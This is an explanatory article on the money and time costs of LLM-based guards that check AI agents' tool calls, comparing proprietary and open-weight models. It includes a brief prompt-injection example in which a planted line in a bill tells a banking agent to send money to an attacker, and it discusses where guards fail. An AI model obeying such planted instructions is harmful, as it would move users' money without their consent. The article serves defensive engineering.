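# What LLM guards on AI agents cost to run, and whether open models can replace proprietary ones

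## What a guard on an agent does and what is paid for

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a request, calls a tool (such as a shell command, a web search or a payment), reads the result and decides what to do next, until it has an answer. Because tools can change things outside the conversation, a bad decision can delete files or send money to a stranger. A guard is a separate check on what the agent reads or does. It allows an action, blocks it or escalates it to a person. Many guards run on a second language model, known as the guard's backbone, and every call to that model costs money and adds delay.

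Anyone paying for such a guard needs to know what the calls will cost. They also need to know whether a cheaper backbone model, or one that anyone can download and run, would block as many dangerous actions and allow as much ordinary work as the expensive one.

### One task, step by step

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment with 97 user tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking accounts. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, each with a hostile instruction in the data the agent reads. Many later studies of guards use AgentDojo. One of them, *StepGuard* (2026), inserts the guard just before each tool call runs.

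In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The agent might need four tool calls: open the file, look up earlier payments to the same company, check the balance, and send the transfer. It then reports back to the user. An attacker might add a line to the bill telling the reader to send as much money as possible to another account, hoping that the agent's model will treat the line as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection.

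A guard can step in at the request, before each tool call runs, before the agent's model reads each result, and when the run ends. Microsoft offers much the same four points in Foundry, its platform for building agents, where the two around the tools exist only for agents. In the example, a check on results could catch the planted line when the file comes back, and a check on actions could catch the transfer to the wrong account, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

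The finished run needs its own check because some failures only show there. For example, an agent may use a secret key properly but fail to delete it from a file afterwards, even though no single action broke a rule. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined coding runs on the model GLM-5.3 that had passed their functional tests. It found such omissions in 56.92% of the runs and forbidden actions in 30.00%. Another language model assigned those labels, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. On a separate set of 240 runs that software engineers had reviewed, the best of 14 existing models found just under half of the omissions.

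### Why the calls multiply

A filter on a chatbot runs once or twice per exchange, on the user's message and perhaps on the reply. On the bill-paying agent, a guard model at all four points would run ten times: once on the request, four times on proposed tool calls, four times on their results and once at the end. With N tool calls, it would run 2N + 2 times, or N times if it checked only the proposed calls. A separate Microsoft specification for governing agents lists eight points, including before and after each call to the agent's own model. The same task would then involve 22 checks, though they need not all use a language model.

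Checking only the user's input and the agent's final answer leaves the tool calls, the dangerous part, unchecked, though it would be cheaper. In the software kit that OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents, input checks run on the first user message and output checks on the final answer, while tool checks run every time the tool they are attached to is called. If an agent pays a bill, the output check runs only after the money has gone. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

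The calls also grow longer as the run goes on. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, a task x and t steps give a trajectory

τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where each a is an action and each o is what came back. The guard computes a verdict r = G(x, τₜ). A guard that acts before execution must also see the proposed next action. If it receives the whole trajectory, its tenth call includes everything that the first nine steps produced, and a single long web page early in the run turns up in the input of every later check.

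Some guards run several checks per decision. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs three in parallel before each tool step, gives each one the agent's full context, and allows up to two rounds of correction before it blocks the call and alerts a person. Running the checks in parallel keeps the wait close to that of the slowest check but doesn't reduce the amount of text they process.

OpenAI lets developers run an input check in parallel with the agent instead of before it. This reduces waiting, but the agent may already have used tokens or run a tool by the time the check flags the input. The check therefore has to finish before the agent makes a payment or deletes anything.

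### Four kinds of guard

A guard's cost depends mostly on how it checks actions. Fixed rules compare an action with a list or pattern and need no model call. For example, a sample rule in OpenAI's documentation rejects any tool call containing "sk-", the first characters of a common kind of secret key. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss whatever their writer did not foresee, so operators often combine them with a model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, auto mode uses fixed rules to clear harmless calls such as file reads and a model to judge riskier ones, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

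Content-moderation models are classifiers for harmful text. The usual example is Llama Guard, a family of small models from Meta. Such models need one call per decision and answer in a few tokens. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that they are "not action-aware", arguing that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding words rather than on the fact that the command can't be undone. AgentTrust is a competing tool, but the objection is fair because content-moderation models are trained on labelled text, not on the consequences of tool calls.

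Agent guard models are trained on tool calls or whole runs. *ToolSafe* (2026) introduces one such model, TS-Guard. These models too give a verdict in one model call.

The remaining kind is a general-purpose chat model with a safety prompt. It receives a written policy and the proposed action, and answers whether to allow the action. This also needs only one call, but builders often wrap the model in a longer procedure. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early guard for agents that makes the model write a plan and then program code for the check. AGrail, a later guard that works through a checklist, took about eight times as long per check as a single guard model in ToolSafe's tests. The developers of the faster model ran those tests.

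An independent comparison supports this. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on the same simulated household robot. Pure rules added practically no time, fine-tuned classifiers added a modest delay, and guards that delegate their checks to large language models were the slowest. The label "rule-based" does not guarantee a fast guard, because some guards with that label call a language model to apply their written rules.

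### Tokens, prices and waiting time

Providers of language models bill by the token, a piece of text that in English averages somewhat less than a word. They charge one price for input, which the model reads, and a higher one for output, which it writes. OpenAI lists these prices in dollars per million tokens for prompts of ordinary length:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Cache write | Output |
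|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 12.50 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all three models, but a guard reads far more than it writes. For a check with 10,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, GPT-6 Sol costs 2 cents for the input and a tenth of a cent for the verdict. The same input costs 10 cents on Astra and a tenth of a cent on Luna. Output makes up a larger share of the cost if the guard reasons at length before it answers, since reasoning counts as output.

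Output matters more for latency, the time the agent waits for the verdict, because a model produces its output one token at a time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) compares two guards on one graphics processor. The paper's own guard writes a decision with a reason, 78 tokens on average, and took 1.57 seconds per step. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard writes 3 tokens and took 0.15 seconds. The agent itself needed 3.75 seconds per step, so the paper's guard lengthened the loop by about 42% and Llama Guard by 4%. With the slower guard's reason, the person who receives an escalated action doesn't have to go through the whole record.

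With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed form of a prompt's opening and charges less for that part when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. This suits a guard, because its policy stays the same from call to call and a trajectory grows only at the end. On Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, a million input tokens cost $1 fresh and 10 cents from the cache. For some newer models, Anthropic charges as little as a fortieth of the fresh price. Storing the opening the first time costs extra, as the cache-write column above shows, so caching saves money only if the opening is reused. A guard that runs on a different model from the agent's needs its own cache, because it cannot use the agent's.

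All this applies to proprietary models, which customers can use only through the owner's service and at the owner's price. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. They then pay for the hardware by the hour, whether it is busy or idle. Hosting companies also sell open-weight models by the token, so their prices can be compared directly with those of proprietary models.

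Such comparisons go out of date fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was lowering the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens, as cheaper Chinese open-weight models put it under pressure. GPT-6 Luna costs half that, or ten cents. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (Ayyamperumal and Ge, 2024) called a judging model prohibitively expensive and slow, but gave no figures. The objection about delay has held up better than the one about price, which is hard to sustain for the smallest models at ten cents per million input tokens.

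The operator does not always pay for the guard. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers on several plans for the guard's extra tokens, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Counting the errors

To judge whether a cheap guard is worth using, we also need to measure its errors. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the guard blocks 17.

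| | Guard blocks | Guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous actions | 8 | 2 |
| 90 harmless actions | 9 | 81 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the guard blocks (9 of 90, or 10%, in this example). The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through (2 of 10, or 20%). Recall is the share of dangerous actions that it blocks (8 of 10, or 80%). Precision is the share of blocked actions that were dangerous (8 of 17, or 47%). F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.59 here.

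Precision and F1 depend heavily on the share of actions that are dangerous. If only one action in a thousand is dangerous, as might happen in routine office work, the same guard, with the same error rates, blocks about 125 harmless actions for every dangerous one, and its precision falls below 1%. An F1 score from a test set that is half attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often the guard will interrupt people at work.

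Errors per action also add up over a task. If false positives are independent, a 10% rate gives a 34% chance of at least one wrongful block in a task of four harmless actions, and an 88% chance in a task of twenty. Even a 1% rate gives an 18% chance over twenty actions, which still means a lot of interruptions for a long-running agent.

Attack success rate and utility describe the agent and its guard together. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their effect despite the guard. It can be well below the miss rate, because the agent's model may ignore the planted instruction or fail to carry it out. In the household simulator, a version of Llama Guard that read only the instruction text let 40.00% of unsafe instructions through, but harm followed in 20.10% of runs. Wang and colleagues measured harm in 47.74% of runs without any guard, which is the baseline for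 the 20.10%.

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the guard in place. In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues measure it both without attacks and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task and the attack leaves no side effects. Utility must also be compared with that of the unguarded agent. The models of 2024 solved less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks, so a guarded agent that scored 60% might have lost very little. An agent that is wrongly blocked can often complete the task another way, but this takes at least one more call to the agent's model and usually one more to the guard.

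## Estimating the cost before deployment

An operator can estimate a guard's cost from a few numbers about the agent's runs and a provider's price list. The estimate is rough, and measurements on real runs should replace it later, but it shows whether the guard will cost closer to a cent or a dollar per task and which part of the bill is worth reducing.

### How the input adds up

Suppose the guard checks n actions in a run. Its fixed instructions, such as the policy and the required form of the verdict, take s tokens. Each step adds d tokens to the trajectory, for the agent's tool call and the result that comes back. A guard that rereads everything takes in s + d tokens at the first check, s + 2d at the second and s + nd at the last. The total is

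T = n·s + d·(1 + 2 + … + n) = n·s + d·n(n + 1)/2.

The first term grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the second grows with its square.

For example, suppose a guard checks 40 actions in a run, and each check includes 3,000 tokens of instructions plus the whole trajectory so far, which grows by 800 tokens per step. The instructions use 120,000 input tokens and the trajectory uses 656,000, for a total of 776,000. A run twice as long needs 2,832,000, more than three and a half times as many. From the seventh action on, the trajectory accounts for more of the total than the instructions do. Halving the instructions in the 40-action run would save only 8% of the input.

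The hardest number to guess is d, because a few long results can dominate it. Anthropic estimates about 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a large documentation page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. If the agent in the example opened one large documentation page at step 5, the page would be part of 35 later checks and add 875,000 tokens, more than the rest of the run combined. It's best to take d from logs of real runs and to look at the longest results as well as the average. A guard can also truncate long results before reading them, but it may then miss an instruction planted further down.

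In the formula, n counts guard calls, not tool calls, so it is larger if the guard also checks results or runs several prompts per action. The operator can quickly check the estimate against the agent's own bill. The agent's model usually rereads the same trajectory at every step, so if the guard checks every action once, its input bill will be roughly the agent's input bill multiplied by the ratio of the guard model's price to the agent model's price.

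### What caching and output change

Most of the 776,000 tokens are repetition. With prompt caching, the operator pays the full price for each piece of text only once. The fresh part is

F = s + n·d,

or 35,000 tokens in the example, and the other 741,000 come from the cache. If a, b and e are the prices per million tokens for fresh input, cached input and output, and the guard writes o tokens per check, the cost of a run is

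C = [a·F + b·(T − F) + e·n·o] / 1,000,000.

At $1 per million tokens and without caching, the input costs $0.78. If repeated input costs a tenth of that, the figure falls to about $0.11. Reasoning of 200 tokens per call at $5 per million adds $0.04. The whole run then costs $0.15, or $0.0037 per check. (Providers that charge 25% extra for storing text would add about another cent to the run.)

Output is only 5% of the bill without caching but more than a quarter with it. If the guard wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per check instead of 200, the output would cost $0.20, almost twice as much as all the input. Once caching works, the length of the guard's reasoning is the next thing to check.

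The cache covers only the unchanged opening of a prompt, so the policy should come first, followed by the trajectory in its original order, and then anything that changes from call to call. If the first line included the current time, the provider would bill every check at the uncached rate.

Stored text also expires. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store it for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour, while OpenAI charges 1.25 times for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. With a five-minute cache, if the agent in the example waits ten minutes for a person's approval at step 30, the next check has to store about 27,000 tokens again, which costs about 3.4 cents instead of 0.4. Longer storage may well be cheaper for agents that run long builds or wait for people.

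Some guards limit the input by dropping old messages. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from Oracle whose prompts for checking an agent's own inputs and tool calls include at most the latest 16 messages, or about eight tool calls with their results. A window of eight steps would cut the example's input from 776,000 tokens to about 354,000. With prompt caching, however, the input would cost about 23 cents with the window, against 11 cents for rereading the whole trajectory from the cache. This is because the text after the instructions changes every time the oldest step drops out, and the provider charges the full price for all of it. Kachuee and colleagues ran their guard's model on their own machines, so a provider's cached price did not apply.

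If the guard checks only a share p of the actions, spread evenly over the run, the uncached bill falls to roughly p times the full one. With caching, the bill falls by less, because the guard must still read every new part of the trajectory once. In the example, checking a quarter of the actions with caching would cost about 6 cents, or 40% of the full bill.

### The bill at current list prices

To turn the example into a real bill, we need dated prices. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-sized proprietary model, at the example's $1 for input and $5 for output, but with cached input at 5 cents. DeepSeek also sells its open-weight model, V4.1 Flash, by the token. In October, it charged 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output, and double that at peak hours, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that rents out the graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models.

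The table shows what the run with 40 checks and 200 output tokens per check would cost at these prices and at those of three other models. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and bills are in cents per run. The last column includes any extra charge from the provider for storing text.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Run without caching | Run with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
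| GPT-6.1 Terra (proprietary) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna (proprietary) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (proprietary) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak (open-weight) | 0.30 | 0.006 | 1.20 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 12.1 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 7.1 | 1.9 |

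The last row uses the price charged by Doubleword, a hosting company. DeepSeek has retired V4 Flash from its own service, as Yotta Labs notes, but other hosts can keep selling it because the weights are public. Continued access matters because changing a guard's model means testing the guard again.

Switching from GPT-6.1 Terra to one of the open-weight models cuts the bill by roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the model, the hour and the caching, while switching to either of the two small proprietary models cuts it by nearly 90%. Among the cheaper models, price alone is therefore no longer a reason to prefer open weights. DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* lists gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 10 cents for input and 70 cents for output, so the uncached run would cost 8.3 cents, practically the same as on Luna.

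The ranking also depends on the discount for cached input, which can matter more than the headline price because a guard reads so much repeated text. Without caching, V4 Flash is the cheapest model in the table. With caching, it falls behind Luna and Haiku, because Doubleword charges a fifth of the fresh price for repeated input, while the other two models' cached input costs a tenth of their fresh price. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth for V4.1 Flash.

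For an agent that completes a thousand such tasks a day, the guard would cost about $121 a day on Terra and $16 on Luna. Several things can push the real figure up:

- Models split the same text into different numbers of tokens and write reasoning of different lengths. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists thinking as the default mode for the V4 models, so a guard that leaves it on may write far more than 200 tokens per check.
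- Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached ones. The example's guard would cross that line at its 122nd check.
- Both OpenAI and Anthropic add 10% on recent models if the customer requires processing in a particular region.

### How long the agent waits

Money is only part of the estimate, since the agent must stand still until a blocking check returns its verdict. The wait for one check is approximately

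t = r + x/u + o/v,

where r is the time for the network and the provider's queue, x the number of uncached input tokens, u the speed at which the model reads them, o the number of output tokens and v the speed at which it writes them. The delay over a run is the sum of t over all checks that the agent has to wait for.

At illustrative speeds of 5,000 tokens per second for reading and 100 for writing, with 0.3 seconds for network and queue delays, each check in the example takes about 2.5 seconds, including 2 seconds to write the 200 tokens of reasoning. Forty checks delay the agent by about 98 seconds. If the guard wrote only a five-token verdict, each check would take half a second, for a total of 20 seconds over the run.

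Average latency doesn't show how often a run will be delayed by a slow call. If one call in a hundred is very slow, a run with 40 checks has a 33% chance of including at least one. Operators therefore set a time limit and must decide what happens when it runs out. Kachuee and colleagues used a limit of 45 seconds per event in their experiments, after which the system cancelled the unfinished checks and let the event through. This keeps the agent running, but when the guard is overloaded, events can go through without being fully checked. For payments and deletions, it would be safer to block the action on a timeout.

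A guard can check an action while it runs, as long as nothing irreversible happens before the verdict. For example, the guard can check a local folder search while the tool runs it, and the system can withhold the result until the check finishes. The check then adds delay only if it takes longer than the search, and only by the difference. A web request is riskier, even if it only fetches a page, because the URL itself can carry stolen data out.

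Similarly, the agent's model can start on its next proposal while the guard checks the latest result. If the guard flags that result, the operator discards the proposal but still pays for it. The next action still has to wait for both the proposal and the check to finish.

Reviewing the finished run is also cheaper because nobody needs to wait for the result. OpenAI takes 30% off the price of several models for background requests that may take up to two hours, and 40% off if they may take up to eight. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing.

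### Renting a GPU instead of paying per call

An operator can also run an open-weight model on a rented GPU and pay by the hour. To find out when this pays, divide the price of the machine per hour, G, by the price of an API call (a call to the provider's service), c:

break-even calls per hour = G/c.

Kachuee and colleagues valued an Nvidia A100 at $4 an hour. At that rate and $0.0037 per API call, the break-even point is about 1,070 calls an hour, which is one call every three or four seconds, or 27 runs of the example's agent. Below that volume, the API is cheaper.

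The result depends heavily on which API the operator would otherwise use. On GPT-6 Luna, the same check costs about $0.0004, which moves the break-even point to about 10,000 calls an hour. At that rate, a single GPU would have to handle almost three calls a second, with an average of 19,400 input tokens each. The GPU can reuse processed text much as an API provider does, but whether it can keep up depends on the model and must be tested.

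Larger models need several GPUs. According to Yotta Labs, the practical minimum for V4.1 Flash is a machine with eight. Even at $4 an hour per GPU, that machine would cost $32 an hour and have to handle about 52,000 calls an hour to beat DeepSeek's own peak price for the same model. Self-hosting looks less expensive in *Gemma 4*, by the consultancy Infinum, which estimates that the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 costs roughly $14 an hour to run, against $28 for a model four times its size. At the example's price of $0.0037 per call, $14 would buy about 3,800 calls and $28 about 7,500.

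All these figures assume that the GPU is busy day and night. A machine rented for the whole week costs the same when the agents are idle, and office agents may be idle for most of that time. The table shows how the break-even point changes, assuming that a GPU costs $4 an hour and an API call costs $0.0037. The 50 working hours, the spare machine and the eight hours of staff time at $100 an hour are illustrative.

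| What the operator pays for | Cost per week | Calls per week to break even | Per hour, all 168 hours | Per hour, 50 working hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | $672 | 180,000 | 1,070 | 3,600 |
| Two GPUs, one as a spare | $1,344 | 361,000 | 2,150 | 7,200 |
| Two GPUs and eight hours of staff time | $2,144 | 575,000 | 3,420 | 11,500 |

A spare machine is hard to avoid if the guard must approve actions before they run, because all the agents stop when the guard fails. Switching the machines off at night lowers the rent, but the operator still has to pay for staff time.

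Traffic peaks can also make self-hosting more expensive than the API. Suppose a guard handles 2,000 calls an hour on average and 8,000 in the busiest hour, and one GPU manages 3,000. The operator has to rent three GPUs to cover the peak, at a total of $12 an hour, while the API would cost about $7.50 an hour on average. Self-hosting costs more here even though the average volume is nearly twice the simple break-even figure. The operator could rent the extra GPUs only for the peak, if they start up fast enough.

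The calculation also assumes that the self-hosted model is as accurate as the one it replaces. One more missed attack or a few more wrongful blocks per day can easily cost more than the GPU.

### Airbnb's comparison

Airbnb has published one of the few cost comparisons from a system in daily use. Gibson and Elmalaha's *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* describes a classifier that checks content on the rental platform against the company's policy on transparent pricing and payment. The platform calls the classifier thousands of times a minute and needs each score within 200 milliseconds, because the content can't appear until the check is done.

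They fine-tuned Gemma 4 E2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of the company's own examples. They then compared it with other open-weight models and several proprietary ones on 10,000 examples held out from training. The open-weight models ran on a single Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, and all models received the same prompt of about 400 words unless noted.

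Training raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902, about the level of the best proprietary models. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of responses arrived within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a median of about 900 milliseconds even with little reasoning, and their slowest 1% of responses took several seconds. An agent that waited for 40 checks from one of these proprietary models would spend about 36 seconds waiting on a typical run.

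A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and descriptions of common mistakes raised the F1 of the proprietary chat models by one to three points and their cost by 20 to 40%. The models fast enough to meet the time limit gained little from it, and the gap remained.

At thousands of calls a minute, the two large proprietary models cost about a hundred times as much as the GPU. They were cheaper only below roughly 15 to 30 calls a minute (900 to 1,800 an hour). The worked example's figure of 1,070 calls an hour falls within that range partly by luck, because Airbnb's prompts are much shorter than the example assumes and the two models cost twice as much per token.

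At Airbnb's volume, even the cheaper proprietary models, such as GPT-6 Luna, cost nearly five times as much as the GPU. This implies a break-even point of hundreds of calls a minute, which few agent operators will reach. One of these cheaper models, TypeSafe's Jev, returns a probability instead of a written verdict and was the most accurate untrained model that answered within 100 milliseconds. TypeSafe doesn't discount cached input, so the long prompt quadrupled Jev's cost.

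Gibson and Elmalaha assumed that 71% of the proprietary models' input came from the cache, which favored those models because the share was lower in practice. In the worked example, 95% of the input comes from the cache, and the input costs 11 cents per run. At 71%, it would cost 28 cents, so an operator should measure the cached share before relying on the lower figure.

The quality comparison instead favors models that return a score, because Gibson and Elmalaha tried all thresholds for them and reported the best F1, whereas most proprietary models gave only a single verdict. They say that two other measures rank the models almost identically, so the advantage is probably small. A score also lets the operator trade some recall for fewer false alarms by moving the threshold. GPT-6.1 Sol reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, but the only way to make that trade was to rewrite the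 prompt.

The company benchmarked a model that its own engineers built with an in-house tool, and I would not assume the quality result applies to agents. The cost result is easier to apply because it follows from public prices. The classifier judges content against one settled policy, while a guard has to follow a trajectory of up to 32,000 tokens in the worked example, which takes more computing per call. Attackers will also change their methods once they notice what the guard blocks. Few operators have hundreds of thousands of labelled agent actions, and collecting them costs money that a comparison of GPU rent with token bills leaves out. Gibson and Elmalaha themselves recommend a large proprietary model with a good prompt for low volumes and for tasks that change from week to week.

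### What it costs to evaluate a guard

Before an operator can choose between guards, somebody has to test them, and this needs its own line in the budget. Kachuee and colleagues give unusually full accounts. They compared their guard with eight other defences and with no defence at all, on six benchmarks and with three different models for the agent. The main comparison cost about $14,000:

| Agent's model | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | GPU-hours | Cost |
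|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,212 | 125 | 277 | $4,100 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1,253 | 150 | 1,050 | $4,600 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1,220 | 110 | 950 | $5,300 |
| Total | 3,685 | 384 | 2,277 | $14,000 |

The rented hardware, at $4 per GPU-hour, accounts for about $9,100 of this, or 65%. The totals cover the guards, the agents and the models that graded the results, so they do not show what any one guard costs to run.

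The six benchmarks contain 8,465 cases. If all three agents ran every case in each of the ten settings, there were about 254,000 runs, at roughly five and a half cents each. A company comparing two guards on 500 of its own cases, with three repetitions, would need 3,000 runs and pay about $165 at that rate. Longer tasks or a more expensive model for the agent could multiply this several times, but it would still be small compared with the cost of staff time for writing and labelling the cases.

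Development is the larger expense. Kachuee and colleagues estimate that they spent about $80,000 in total, including earlier versions and tests of individual components, which is nearly six times the cost of the main comparison. Part of that work was an automated loop in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrote the guard's prompts and tested them on development data drawn from a pool of 2,200 samples. A budget for tuning a guard's prompts this way should cover many rounds of testing as well as the final run.

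## Measuring the overhead on a running agent

A guard changes the steps an agent takes, which an estimate from list prices doesn't account for. A blocked agent may use more tokens by trying again or taking a longer route, or it may use fewer by giving up. To find the full cost, the operator has to run the same tasks with and without the guard and compare the totals.

### Setting up the comparison

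Both sets of runs need the same version of the agent's model, the same settings and tools, and the same starting data. Agents often take a different path on an identical task, so each task needs several repetitions. Alternating guarded and unguarded runs also helps, because a slow hour at the provider then affects both. For every run, the operator records:

- the number of calls to the agent's model and to the guard's model
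- fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each model
- the cost in dollars, including the rent for any GPU
- the time from the request to the final answer, and how much of it the agent spent waiting for the guard
- each block, and what the agent did next
- whether the agent completed the task and, if there was an attack, whether it succeeded

The two models need separate accounts because the extra cost has two parts:

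extra cost = G + (A₁ − A₀).

G is the cost of the guard's own calls, and A₁ and A₀ are the costs of the agent's model with and without the guard. An estimate from list prices covers only G. The difference A₁ − A₀ is positive if blocks lead to retries and negative if the guard ends runs early.

The operator can measure G directly in a third set of runs, in which the guard judges every action but the system ignores the verdicts, so the agent behaves as it would without a guard. If the agent already runs without a guard, the operator can do this on live traffic without adding risk.

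Comparing task completion rates requires a large sample. With 500 tasks in each set and a completion rate near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a small drop may be due to chance.

Most published tests consist largely of attacks or risky instructions. Some guards do their most expensive work only when something looks suspicious, so they can cost far more on such a test than in everyday office use. Budget estimates should therefore be based on measurements from ordinary tasks.

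### Dollars per step

SafeMCP is a guard built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It runs on the server that provides the agent's tools. For each proposed tool call, it predicts the resulting state and blocks the call if that state would be unsafe. Otherwise it lets the call run and removes risky tools from the list the agent sees next.

In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) calculated their guard's cost on ToolEmu, which gives an agent 144 instructions and uses another language model to simulate its tools. Without a guard, the agent made 584 calls to its model, costing $2.42. With SafeMCP, it made 382 calls, costing $1.48, and the guard added $0.02. The guard cost about $0.00006 per guarded step, roughly a seventieth of the cost of a call to the agent's model.

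The bill fell because the guard stopped unsafe runs early, and ToolEmu produces many of them. An unguarded agent on GPT-4o avoided unsafe behavior in only 42% of cases. In ordinary office work, the guard would stop few runs early. If the agent made all 584 calls and the guard checked each one, the bill would rise by about 1.4%.

Two other guards in the same comparison show why the guard's cost and the agent's cost should be counted separately. AgentMonitor runs on GPT-4o, so each check costs as much as a call to the agent's model. It brought the total to $3.87, even though the agent made fewer calls. RL-Guard's own calls cost only 4 cents, but it makes the agent propose several candidate actions per step, so the agent made 756 calls to its model and the total rose to $3.17.

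Wang and colleagues estimated these costs by multiplying the number of calls by an average input length and a list price. They left out output tokens, which understates the cost of SafeMCP in particular, because it writes out a prediction and its reasoning before each verdict. By the paper's formula, 382 agent calls should also cost about $1.58 instead of $1.48, which would reduce the saving from 38% to about 34%. The runs are also short, with about four agent calls each, and a check late in a long run would have to process much more text.

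The guard's percentage overhead depends mostly on how much the agent costs to run. If the agent also ran on Qwen3-8B, each check would cost about as much as the agent's own call, so the guard would nearly double the bill while still costing $0.00006 per step. If a report gives only the percentage, the same guard can look cheap or expensive depending on the agent's cost.

### Seconds per step

The same applies to waiting time. *SAFETY SENTRY* measured the delays quoted earlier (1.57 seconds per check for its own guard, 0.15 for Llama Guard 3) on a GPT-5.5 agent, using 50 test cases with 277 tool steps in total. An average case took about 21 seconds without a guard. The paper's own guard added almost nine seconds, and Llama Guard 3 added less than one. If the agent took 15 seconds per step instead of 3.75, the paper's guard would add 10% to the running time instead of 42%.

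The slower guard decides whether the system should execute the action, refuse it or ask a person, whereas Llama Guard gives only a verdict. The slower guard outputs its decision before the explanation, so the system can start an approved action while the guard is still generating the explanation.

The measurement should also include the time people take to answer the guard's questions. On the paper's main test set, the guard asked a person about 5% of the actions it should have allowed without asking. If each reply takes a minute, these questions add an average of three seconds to every action that should have been allowed, about twice as long as the check itself takes. On an email service that was not in the training data, the rate was 16%, which would add about ten seconds.

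Both guards ran on a single Nvidia A40 GPU. Adding the 0.3-second network delay assumed earlier would make Llama Guard's check take three times as long, but the slower guard's check would take only a fifth longer. Network delay therefore matters most for the fastest guards, which may lose much of their speed advantage if an operator hosts them far from the agent.

The delay also depends on load. A GPU that handled the 1.57-second checks one at a time could keep up with about three busy agents before a queue formed. Servers usually batch requests, processing several at once. This allows more checks per hour and lowers the cost of each, but an individual check may take longer. A delay measured with one agent on an idle A40 is therefore a poor guide to the delay with fifty agents on a different GPU. The operator should measure on the hardware that will run the guard, at the expected load, and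 record the delay for the slowest 1% of checks as well as the median.

### When a low cost means that the agent has stopped working

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost, time and utility of several defences against prompt injection. It tests them on AgentDyn, which has 560 attack cases in simulated shopping, software and everyday tasks. AgentDyn's runs are longer than AgentDojo's. Some of the instructions in its data are legitimate, so an agent that ignores all of them will fail.

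| Defence | How it works | Cost (millions of weighted tokens) | Seconds per task | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.50 | 53.50 | 35.36% | 51.07% |
| Tool filter | Restricts the agent's tools | 0.78 | 24.60 | 5.36% | 5.89% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request | 14.68 | 65.70 | 38.39% | 34.82% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 16.46 | 74.47 | 35.18% | 48.21% |
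| ProtectAI | Removes text that a classifier flags | 22.56 | 100.98 | 0.89% | 1.43% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that a classifier flags | 28.38 | 117.89 | 3.21% | 1.43% |
| CaMeL | Controls where information may flow | 30.94 | 212.19 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DRIFT | Plans the run and checks departures from the plan | 19.83 | 236.80 | 19.11% | 3.57% |
| ActGuard | Traces suspicious actions to the text behind them | 19.48 | 105.74 | 47.50% | 2.14% |

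The cost column counts each output token as four input tokens, in line with DeepSeek's prices, and is not in dollars.

The tool filter stops most attacks and cuts the cost by 95%, but it saves money because it prevents the agent from doing most of its work. The agent completes only 30 of the 560 tasks with the filter, compared with 198 without a defence.

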